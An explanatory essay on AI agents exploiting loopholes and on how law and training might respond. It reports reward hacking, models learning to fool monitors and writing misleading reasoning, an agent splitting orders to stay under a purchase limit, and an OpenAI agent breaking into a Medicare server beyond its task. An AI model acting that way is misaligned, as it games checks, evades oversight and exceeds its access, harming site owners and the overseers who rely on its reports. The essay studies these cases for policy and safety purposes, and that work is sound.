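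Inoculation limits how much exploiting a rule damages the rest of a model's behavior, but it doesn't prevent the exploitation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists it as one of three methods that worked in Anthropic's study, along with preventing the exploits and diversifying safety training. Other researchers have had mixed results reproducing the original misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models consistently learned to exploit tests but became more broadly misaligned on only some measures. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models still learned to exploit the tests but wrote reasoning that made it look as though they were solving the problem.

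A third approach uses the monitor without making it part of the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) proposes adding a small set of extra parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. When the monitor flags an answer, training on that answer can change only these extra parameters. Developers later delete them, which removes much of the unwanted behavior. Training gives the model no incentive to fool the monitor, because being flagged doesn't reduce its reward.

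In Cloud's experiments, models trained with ordinary penalties learned to exploit the grader in ways the monitor missed, while the new method reduced or stopped the exploitation and kept the improvement on the intended task. Most of these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. A related test on a model with 32 billion parameters gave a similar result, but the method has not yet been shown to work in training a leading model.

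Gray Swan measured low cheating rates for OpenAI's newest model, which also suggests that developers can reduce exploitation substantially. It is harder to know how much of that improvement would hold in settings that look nothing like a test, where a company most needs its agents to respect a rule's purpose.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

The Supreme Court's ruling against Evelyn Gregory changed her tax bill but not her wish to pay less tax. A reviewer's verdict on an AI agent can change the agent itself, if the developer trains the agent on it. That could be an advantage over courts, because the agent might learn to respect the limit. But it might also learn which split orders the reviewer overlooks, and in either case the reviewer would find fewer violations.

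A careful developer could therefore use the verdicts to cancel purchases and find badly designed tasks, but keep them out of the reward. The drawback is that the agent may split orders again. If the developer does train on the verdicts, it should keep a second reviewer whose verdicts are never used in training. If the first reviewer starts flagging fewer purchases and the second doesn't, the agent has probably learned to get past the first.

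Penalties also work differently for AI agents. Fear of a penalty can stop a taxpayer from trying a scheme. Some agents respond to stated odds, as in the purchasing experiment, but fining an agent's owner does not change the agent unless somebody retrains or replaces it.

The closest thing to a penalty is selection. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that customers give more work to agents that complete their jobs, while platforms cut off agents that break rules. Selection can favor respect for a rule's purpose only if whoever selects the agents checks more than whether the task was completed. In an automated test that checks only for completion, an agent that splits the desk order gets full marks every time. In the office, the employee who gets twelve desks by Friday may also be satisfied, and the agent will probably get the next order unless somebody asks the manager.

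## Who finds out and who pays when an AI agent exploits a gap?

An outsider usually learns that an AI agent has exploited a gap only if the company running the agent keeps records and decides to share them. New reporting laws in three American states cover disasters but leave out nearly all lawful exploits. Compensation for a lawful exploit is also hard to get, because most claims require someone to have broken a legal duty.

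### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, the agent found that the Medicare server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without requiring an account or password. It read program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

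Even this incident, which was a break-in rather than the use of a loophole, took months to come to light. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

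The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident, and at least 29 more passed before the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its response. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have since told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

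### Logs and identifiers

OpenAI could find the breach two months later because it had kept records of what its agents did. A useful log includes the agent's instructions, the tools it used, the sites it contacted and the payments it made. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), recommends comprehensive logging and continuous monitoring of agents. But the log normally stays with the company that runs the agent. A website's owner sees only the requests that reach its server, and may not know that they came from an AI agent or whose agent it was.

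An agent identifier would help with this. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information such as its past incidents. The identifier could work much like a car's license plate. A company would register its agent with a trusted body, the agent would show a signed credential to every shop it deals with, and the shop would store the credential with the order. If something went wrong, a court could order the trusted body to name the company.

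Identifiers also make split transactions easier to spot, because an auditor can search by company and add up orders that several agents placed at different shops. After the flash crash of 2010, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to create a similar system for share trading, a single database that traces orders from start to finish and links them to customers.

The database drew years of objections about cost and privacy, and agent identifiers would probably do the same. Someone who wants to avoid being traced could also run a downloaded model without an identifier. Shops could refuse to deal with agents without identifiers or limit them to small purchases, but they would lose some honest customers.

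A person reading a complete log may still miss a loophole, because each action in it can be lawful. Someone with access to the log therefore needs a reason to look for loopholes and a duty to report any they find.

### Three state reporting laws

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, all require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them:

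| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

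All three use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" results in actual harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

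A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as theft.

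A lawful but abusive act would almost never count under any of the three laws. Suppose agents working for 2,000 companies find the same tax loophole and save each company $1 million. The treasury loses $2 billion, but the agents stole nothing and did what their users wanted. The loss also comes from 2,000 separate tax returns, so it is hard to call it a single incident. (Tax reporting rules avoid this problem by listing features that often accompany avoidance, whether or not the scheme is lawful.)

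The Medicare breach would probably not have counted either, since it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. If it had counted, and OpenAI first understood on August 12 what had happened, the company would have had to report it by August 15 under the 72-hour deadline and by August 27 under California's, both before September 10. But the deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so neither would have shortened the first eight weeks.

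The reports also go to state officials, and the laws do not require developers to tell the victims. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A shop that loses money to an agent's trick is unlikely to learn about it from these summaries.

Illinois's annual audits check the developer's policies rather than individual actions, so they may not uncover an exploit. The law requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor examines whether it has done so. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The law would not require an auditor who came across thousands of agents using a tax loophole to report it.

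All three laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter on that post thinks the most capable Claude models used more. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but do not require it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definition, and must review it every year.

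Australia may go further. A government review of the Medicare breach recommended considering compulsory reports of AI safety problems, including "misaligned behaviour", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted the recommendation and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Depending on its wording, the duty could cover an agent that exploited a gap against its user's wishes, but it would be less likely to cover one that exploited a gap after being told to save money.

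### Who pays?

Suppose a catering company uses an AI agent to order supplies. A software firm sells the agent, which runs on a model from an AI developer. One wholesaler offers a $20 credit for every new account, and its terms do not limit how many accounts a customer may open. The agent opens 5,000 accounts in the caterer's real name and collects $100,000 in credit. The wholesaler wants the money back and could try to get it from the caterer (the user), the software firm (the deployer) or the developer.

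Contract and agency law tend to hold the user responsible. The American E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't specify when an action is attributable, but with human agents, courts ask whether the principal authorized the act or gave the other side good reason to think so. Software cannot legally be an agent in this sense, so courts tend to treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. The caterer would therefore be bound by the wholesaler's terms. But those terms allowed the 5,000 accounts, so the wholesaler would have to persuade a judge that the caterer had acted in bad faith.

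Under employer-style liability, a company pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the company was careful. The same rule for AI would usually make the user or the deployer pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026, California has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

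But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and wrongs such as fraud depend on what the employee knew or intended. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed judging AI systems by objective standards of behavior instead, because the systems have no intentions in the legal sense. Even by those standards, an agent that didn't lie and complied with the wholesaler's terms has probably committed no legal wrong.

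The wholesaler could sue the user, the deployer or the developer for negligence, depending on who failed to take reasonable care. It would have to show that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A developer that has published high cheating rates for its own model could hardly argue that exploitation was unforeseeable, even if nobody predicted this particular trick. But the wholesaler has lost only money, and courts generally do not award negligence damages for financial loss unless the claimant also suffered injury or property damage.

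Australia is considering a criminal offense somewhat like negligence. It would apply if a company's AI model behaved harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly.

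Product liability makes the developer or the deployer pay for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. The European Union's new directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software. It would help a worker injured by an AI-controlled machine but not the wholesaler, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data. American product liability law also leaves most purely financial losses to contract law.

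Strict liability goes further and requires neither carelessness nor a defect. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. A company that sets off explosives must pay for a neighbor's broken windows, however careful it was. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for extending strict liability to developing and deploying advanced AI, which would make developers pay for many harms even when nobody could prove they had been careless.

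But strict liability still requires a harm that the law recognizes. A bakery that takes customers from its neighbor by charging less doesn't owe the neighbor for the lost sales. If developers had to pay for every financial loss their agents caused, they would have to pay for ordinary competition too. Somebody must first decide that opening 5,000 accounts was an abuse, as a tax court does when it finds that a transaction lacks economic substance. After that finding, the taxpayer owes the tax without any proof of fault. A similar rule for contracts could make the caterer return the $100,000 without making anyone pay damages.

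### Fines and damages

State fines for breaking the AI reporting laws are small relative to the biggest developers' revenue. Fortune reported in November, based on a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every eight minutes at that rate.

That comparison makes the law look weaker than it is, because the fine punishes violations such as missing a report, and damages for the harm itself are separate. The New York law does not let injured people sue over violations of the act, but it preserves their rights under other laws. If a company's agent wrongfully causes $500 million in losses, a court can order the company to pay that amount whether or not it reported the incident on time.

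### Defendants too poor to pay

A large award deters only companies that could pay it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who could cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care. With strict liability, a company chooses its level of care to minimize

cost of care + p × min(loss, assets)

where p is the chance of an accident. The company can lose no more than it has, so it ignores any harm beyond that.

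Suppose a start-up runs an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. A monitoring system that costs $200,000 a year would halve that chance. Monitoring is worthwhile for society because it prevents an average of $250,000 in losses a year. But if the start-up has only $2 million, it can't lose more than that, so monitoring saves it an average of $10,000 a year. It would need $40 million in assets before monitoring paid for itself.

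A negligence rule works a little better here. A company that monitors its agent properly would owe nothing after an accident, so monitoring removes its entire 1% risk of losing everything and is worthwhile once the company has $20 million in assets. But anyone harmed by a careful company's agent gets nothing, and the start-up with $2 million still does not monitor.

Compulsory insurance could change the start-up's decision. An insurer that covers the full loss would have to charge at least $500,000 a year without monitoring and $250,000 with it, so monitoring would save the start-up more than it costs. This works only if the insurer can check that the monitoring is on. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the start-up has even less reason to be careful because its $2 million is safe.

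A bond avoids this problem because the company deposits its own money in advance and loses it if its agent causes harm. American states often require bonds from mining companies to ensure somebody pays to restore the land. But a start-up with $2 million cannot deposit $50 million, so a bond large enough to cover the loss would keep it out of the market.

Some harms would be too large for any company or insurer to cover. Weil proposes charging developers extra for near misses. Suppose that out of 1,000 similar incidents, 999 cause $1 million in damage each and one causes $100 billion. If the developer could pay only $20 billion, it would ignore the other $80 billion. A court could add about $80 million in punitive damages to each of the 999 smaller cases, so that the developer would face the full expected cost before the disaster happened.

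The Medicare breach might be such a near miss, since Albanese called its direct effects minor but warned that an incident elsewhere could be more serious. But nobody knows whether one in 1,000 such breaches would be catastrophic or one in a million, and the punitive damages would be about a thousand times larger in the first case. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the actual damages will be constitutional, although it has sometimes considered harm that could have happened.

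### Why copies of one model are hard to insure

Insurance depends on accidents happening to different customers at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of its AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never get more than 130, so $130 million will almost always cover a year's claims.

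Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and a flaw affects either every copy or none. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. It would have to keep about 77 times as much money available, and charge its customers for doing so. Real losses would fall between these extremes, because businesses give their agents different tasks and limits.

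Shared software has already caused failures like this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. By then other insurers were selling special policies for AI errors, but they can cap what they pay.

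The American nuclear industry offers one way to cover rare, very large losses. The operator of each plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors share the extra cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. But the United States has more than 90 reactors and only a handful of leading AI developers, so each developer would have to pay a much larger share.

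### The case against heavy liability

Heavy liability could delay or prevent useful products. A developer whose agents help hospitals schedule operations gets only part of the benefit, through fees, and patients get much of the rest. If the developer must pay for all the harm its agents cause, it may abandon a product that does far more good than harm. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several American companies to stop making vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.

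The usual reply is that removing liability leaves the people harmed by the agent to pay for the losses. A fund like the one for vaccine injuries can compensate victims and protect developers from liability. But it does less to make products safer if every developer pays the same tax regardless of how careful it is. An AI fund could charge developers more for models that cheat more often in tests, as long as those models also cheat more often in real use.

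Developers also object to paying for their customers' choices. If the caterer had told its agent to get every possible credit from the wholesaler, it would seem unfair to blame the company that trained the model. New York's law expressly lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Courts can divide damages according to fault, so the caterer could pay most of them if it asked for the exploit, and the developer or deployer could pay more if the agent did it unasked. To decide how to divide them, a court needs the log of the caterer's instructions.

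Heavy liability could also make companies less willing to look for harm. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expected a lawsuit over every discovery might search less or delete its logs sooner. Legislators could require companies to keep the logs, and courts could presume that any logs a company destroyed contained evidence against it. Legislators could also set lower penalties for companies that report their own incidents, much as American tax law halves the penalty for a failed scheme if the taxpayer disclosed it on the return.

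## Can lawmakers, regulators and courts correct faster by using AI?

AI can help lawmakers find gaps much sooner, but closing them can still take years. Congress took six years to act on syndicated easements after the IRS identified the problem, and finding the gap sooner would not necessarily have shortened that delay.

Lawmakers would gain more by testing a rule before it takes effect. In 2022, American officials could have asked a model how a chip designer might stay below the new export limits. An obvious answer is to slow down the chip's data exchange, and the officials could have rewritten the limit on it before Nvidia designed the A800. Ringe and Folkerts, who found the citation errors in German regulations, think lawmakers will have to harden the legislative process, perhaps by using advanced AI themselves.

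### Three ways to search for gaps

The simplest way to use AI to find loopholes is to give a language model the text of a law, explain the law's purpose, and ask how someone could comply with the text and still defeat the purpose. The model can list suspected gaps within minutes, but lawyers then have to check them, since models often include schemes that could not work. If a model flags 1,000 gaps in a tax code and each takes nine hours to check, checking them all would take one lawyer about five years.

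Another way is to build a working model of the law and let simulated companies search for the structure with the lowest tax. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles tried this in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), using the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020. They translated about a dozen legal sources into Prolog, a logic-based programming language. A simulated American technology company starts with one patent. It can set up subsidiaries, license the patent to them, or transfer it to one of them. Its sales in each country are fixed, and the program calculates the tax on every structure the company tries.

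In the model, the German market brings in $300 million, and the owner of a patent can charge 90% of a licensee's revenue. Suppose the German subsidiary licenses the patent from a Dutch company, which licenses it from an Irish company managed from Bermuda. The German subsidiary pays $270 million to the Dutch company, which pays $243 million, or 81% of the German revenue, to the Irish one. Ireland treated companies managed from abroad as foreign, so that $243 million could escape almost all tax.

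A partly random search tried many structures, favoring profitable ones. Companies with the same sales should pay roughly the same tax, so a large difference suggests a loophole. When Fratrič and colleagues sorted the structures by profit after tax, they found groups separated by sharp drops in profit. Structures in the most profitable group used two Dutch provisions on low-tax jurisdictions about 2.9 times each on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program then looked for what the most profitable structures had in common, and what it found matched the core of the Double Irish.

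About 83% of the structures this program flagged were highly profitable, and it seems to have flagged 67% of all highly profitable structures. (The paper gives 67% as the share of ordinary structures that the program correctly did not flag, but its other scores are consistent only if the paper swapped two labels.) The test was also easier than a real search, because the researchers knew the scheme and chose the laws it depends on. Someone searching for an unknown loophole would have to include laws that nobody suspects.

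Translating those laws is the main obstacle. Fratrič and colleagues found that even larger language models did not do it well enough, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt that the approach can cover a whole tax code, because even a few sections take so much work. People also have to decide how to fix the law. Fratrič and colleagues warn that a ban based on their results could catch honest companies, and suggest restricting only the most severe schemes.

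The third method uses mathematical logic. In the essay *Posting Through the Singularity*, Yale law professor Shapiro (2026) describes how computer scientists use theorem provers and model checkers to verify that software is safe. Faulty device drivers had been crashing Windows, so Microsoft began using a model checker to find the faults before the drivers shipped. Shapiro argues that machines can find legal loopholes before lawyers do.

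To apply the method to the office's purchase limit, someone would have to write two statements in formal logic. The first is the rule that any order above 5,000 dollars needs approval. The second is the intended guarantee that nobody spends more than 5,000 dollars on one need without approval. The checker looks for a case that satisfies the first statement and breaks the second, and soon finds three orders of 4,000 dollars. If it can show that no such case exists, the office has a proof, which neither of the other methods can provide. But the proof covers only the logical version of the rule, so a person still has to confirm that this version means the same as the original.

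According to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a summary of an interview with Shapiro, his company uses this approach for the rules on employee benefit plans. The software can show which rules led to each answer. Shapiro warns against using it for questions such as negligence or due process, which can't be reduced to neat conditions. The method therefore suits rules much better than standards, and it would have trouble with most anti-abuse doctrines. Shapiro also expects people to use the same tools to search contracts for loopholes like the one J. Crew found.

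| Method | Input | Output | What people must check | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The law's text and purpose | Suspected gaps in plain language | Whether each gap is real and matters | Experts' time |
| Simulated companies | Laws in code and a simple economy | Low-tax structures and the provisions they use | Whether the code is accurate and the structure abusive | Translating the law |
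| Logical verification | The rule and its purpose in formal logic | A case that defeats the purpose, or a proof that none exists | Whether the logic means what the law means | Vague terms and unclear purposes |

No government is widely known to routinely search its draft laws for loopholes in any of these ways. The closest example may be the TUM Legal Tech Group in Munich, Germany, which works with ministries and courts and has a project on AI-supported drafting of tax law. The project's stated aim is "digital-ready" tax law rather than closing gaps, although better drafting could close some. French researchers who translated family-benefit rules into a formal language found an error in the official benefits calculator, not a loophole in the law. The IRS uses AI to choose which large partnerships to audit, but that helps it find suspicious returns after they are filed.

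### Who gains more?

Regulators have an advantage because they set the procedure. They can require a license before anyone acts, or force companies to disclose new arrangements. They can also test a draft in private for months. American agencies lose part of this advantage when they publish a proposal for comment, because exploiters can then study it before it takes effect.

Governments may also get the strongest models first. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. A month is long enough to do a last check of a finished regulation, but not to draft a tax law.

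Exploiters, however, can adopt a new model on the day it comes out, while an agency may still be working through its purchasing and security rules. A company also knows its own plans and costs, whereas a tax authority may learn of a transaction only from a return filed the following year.

An exploiter also needs only one gap. Suppose a new tax law has 20 gaps and the government finds each with a probability of 95%. If its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 20 is only 36%:

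0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The government is better off if everyone uses the same model, because exploiters will tend to miss the same gaps the government missed. But a stronger model could find those gaps later, so the government would have to test the law again whenever one was released. An anti-abuse doctrine also makes finding a single gap less useful to exploiters, since it can cover a gap that every test missed.

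Exploiters' largest advantage may be the amount of existing law that nobody has searched for loopholes. Benefit rules, local permits and old regulations contain gaps that were never worth paying a lawyer to find. A regulator can test one new rule thoroughly but cannot check centuries of existing law with the same care, while an exploiter can start with the laws that offer the most money.

Legal work may not become as cheap as this argument assumes. Lawfare has published a research report arguing that professional regulation and competition between opposing sides could prevent the large savings many people expect. For example, opposing lawyers who use AI can each produce more arguments, which the other side has to answer. The extra work would slow down exploiters whose schemes end up in court, but it would do little to stop a company from using a loophole that nobody challenges.

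Regulators probably have the advantage over exploiters with a new, narrow rule that they can test first and amend quickly, but exploiters probably have the advantage with almost all other rules.

### Microsoft's repair backlog

AI has already made software flaws much easier to find, and Microsoft's engineers have had to rush to keep up. In 2026, Anthropic gave Microsoft and other organizations early access to its Mythos model so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Dudley and Burke's ProPublica investigation, *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026), describes a recording of a mid-May meeting of Microsoft engineers. In April alone, the model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, a program for managing documents, and it found even more in the first half of May. A manager said the engineers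 were in "a mad dash" to catch up. They expected the rest of the world to have similar tools by May 31, about two weeks later.

According to internal documents described in Techdirt's republished version of the investigation, Mythos had found hundreds of critical or important bugs across Microsoft's products, and engineers had not patched most of them by mid-May. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical bugs first, then the important ones in August, and only then start on about 300 "moderate" ones. Microsoft defended this order and said it had long taken combinations of bugs into account. It would not say how many it had fixed since the meeting, and it is unclear whether attackers have used any of the bugs.

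Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic, warned that Microsoft might be underestimating the risk, because an attacker can combine four minor bugs into a serious one. Lawyers can combine clauses in the same way. J. Crew, for example, combined exceptions in its loan agreement to move its trademarks. A reviewer who ranked each exception separately might have left them all until last.

The arithmetic of a backlog is simple:

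backlog = (gaps found per month − gaps closed per month) × months

Finding more gaps in tax law does not reduce losses until somebody closes them. Suppose a tax authority's tools confirm 40 gaps a month and the government can close ten. After a year, the authority will have a list of 360 open gaps, which would be very valuable to anyone who stole it. The authority might still be better off than if it had found none, since it could watch for people using them.

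### Why statutes are harder to repair than code

Microsoft can change its own code without anyone's permission, but a legislature needs a majority to close a loophole, and some members may want to keep it. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Tax Code* points out that lobbyists have some tax loopholes written into the law on purpose, such as a special break for oil and gas investment partnerships in the 2017 American tax law. A search tool can't determine whether legislators should keep such a provision.

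Engineers can also test a patched program thousands of times before releasing it. Legislators can't test a statute this way, because its effect depends on how people respond and what judges decide years later. Software companies usually keep a weakness secret until the patch is ready, but legislators have to debate an amendment in public. The debate reveals the loophole while it is still open, and people can profit from it unless the amendment is retroactive.

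Even working out the current wording of a law after an amendment can be difficult, because the amending statute often just lists words to insert or delete. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is hard to get a reliable, up-to-date text of a German statute promptly, and tests whether language models could produce one, using 908 pairs of amendments and laws. A system that rewrote rules every week would make this problem much worse.

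Law has an advantage over code because a judge can sometimes reject an exploit before anyone amends the law, while a computer carries out a faulty instruction exactly as written. This makes the courts' capacity especially important.

### Flooded agencies and courts

The IRS and the Treasury are receiving an overwhelming number of comments on proposed tax rules, many of them written by AI (Cohn, 2026, *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules*). American agencies have to respond to every significant point, and a court can throw out a rule if they don't. If 100,000 comments arrive and each takes ten minutes to read, an agency needs about nine people working full time for a year to read them all. While the agency works through the comments, people can keep using any loophole the rule would close.

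Agencies were getting floods of comments before modern AI. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. Many of these used identical text, which made them easy to group, but a language model can write the same objection in 10,000 different ways. Agencies can use another model to group comments by meaning, but their staff must still find the few that raise a new point.

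Courts face a similar problem. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Legal Advice Overwhelms Bavarian Social Courts*, people in Bavaria are using AI tools to bring unsound claims, which are causing significant delays. The entry is a short AI-written summary that doesn't give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell how much such claims have increased. But German social courts, which decide disputes over pensions and other benefits, are easy to overload. Claimants usually pay no court fees and do not need a lawyer, and judges have to investigate the facts themselves.

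A small increase in claims can be enough to create a growing backlog. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 950. If AI increases filings by 10%, the court will receive 1,045 a month, and the backlog will grow by 45 cases a month, reaching 540 after a year. The court could charge a fee, but this would also deter people with good claims and little money. Some of the new claims will be good ones that nobody would have brought without AI, and turning those away would not be a success.

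### AI in the courtroom

Courts could use AI to decide cases faster, and some have taken small steps to do so. According to AI Justice Atlas (2026), Germany's courts and prosecution service increasingly use AI, under strong constitutional oversight. A higher court in Stuttgart uses a program to sort thousands of appeals about diesel emissions so that judges can handle similar ones together. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no oral hearing. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews each decision.

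Legal Theory Blog's *Yung on the End of Law* (2026) summarizes the wider debate about AI in law. Supporters hope for easy access to justice, consistent reasoning and decisions free of human bias. Critics fear that nobody will understand the decisions or be accountable for them, and that law will lose the judgment it needs. The law professor Corey Rayburn Yung replies that neither argument is new, because each earlier stage of law's development also tried to limit human error.

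AI could help people know what the law requires before they act. If a model could reliably predict how judges would apply a vague standard, a company could get something like an advance ruling within seconds, which would answer much of the objection that anti-abuse doctrines are uncertain. But exploiters could use the model too. If it wrongly approves one abusive scheme in 1,000, someone who submits 3,000 independent variations has about a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. The authority would therefore have to limit and record queries, and an approval should not protect anyone who kept asking until they got one.

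Courts also owe the losing side reasons. A language model can write fluent reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. Supporters of using AI can fairly reply that human judges do this too, and that anyone can examine the written reasons on their merits. Logical systems show their reasoning more reliably because they can list every step. But TalksOnLaw, introducing a conversation with Shapiro, notes that if the logic is correct but people cannot follow it, legal reasoning starts to look like an appeal to authority. A taxpayer who receives a 4,000-step proof that her scheme is abusive has reasons in a sense, but she would struggle to contest them.

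A right of appeal to a human judge would catch some mistakes, and supporters could say that a quick AI decision with an appeal is better than waiting two years for a first hearing. Whether it is better depends on how many people appeal. If AI decides 100,000 cases a year and 5% of the losers appeal, judges will have up to 5,000 appeals to hear. Judges may also simply agree with the AI. If every court uses the same model, they will all make the same mistakes, and higher courts will lose the disagreements between human judges that show where the law is unclear. *Future frontiers for research in law and AI* (O'Keefe, Maas and Tay, 2025) suggests that people should probably always hold some roles, such as judge on the highest court.

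### Rules that update themselves

A government could go further and let an AI system rewrite a rule whenever the system found a gap. O'Keefe, Maas and Tay see the appeal of this, since exploiters can often act before lawmakers patch a gap. But constitutions often make lawmaking slow on purpose, so speeding it up may be unwise and is sometimes illegal. The three call for research into procedures that could patch the law quickly while respecting constitutional limits. AI could also help by speeding up negotiations and drafting a patch that reflects what legislators have already agreed.

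Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against making new rules to keep up with technology. Legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, he writes, and the largest companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Agencies then find it so hard to change a rule that it becomes outdated. Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws about contracts, injuries and crime, and let judges adapt them case by case. This avoids hasty patches, but it requires courts with time to hear the cases. Cases like Liberty Global's already take years, and many more claims would leave judges with less time for each.

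Some laws already change automatically. American tax brackets rise with inflation every year, and few people object. Congress chose the formula, and anyone can check the result. A system that closes loopholes, however, has to decide what each rule is for. Legislators disagree about the purpose of provisions like the lower tax rate on carried interest, so whoever wrote the system's instructions would decide that question for them.

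A compromise would be to let an AI system propose a patch, have an official approve it, and make it expire unless the legislature confirms it. Under a similar procedure in American drug law, officials can ban a new synthetic drug for two years, with a possible one-year extension, while they decide whether to ban it permanently. This works for a few drugs at a time. If an AI system proposed 500 temporary patches a year, legislators would probably confirm most of them without reading them.
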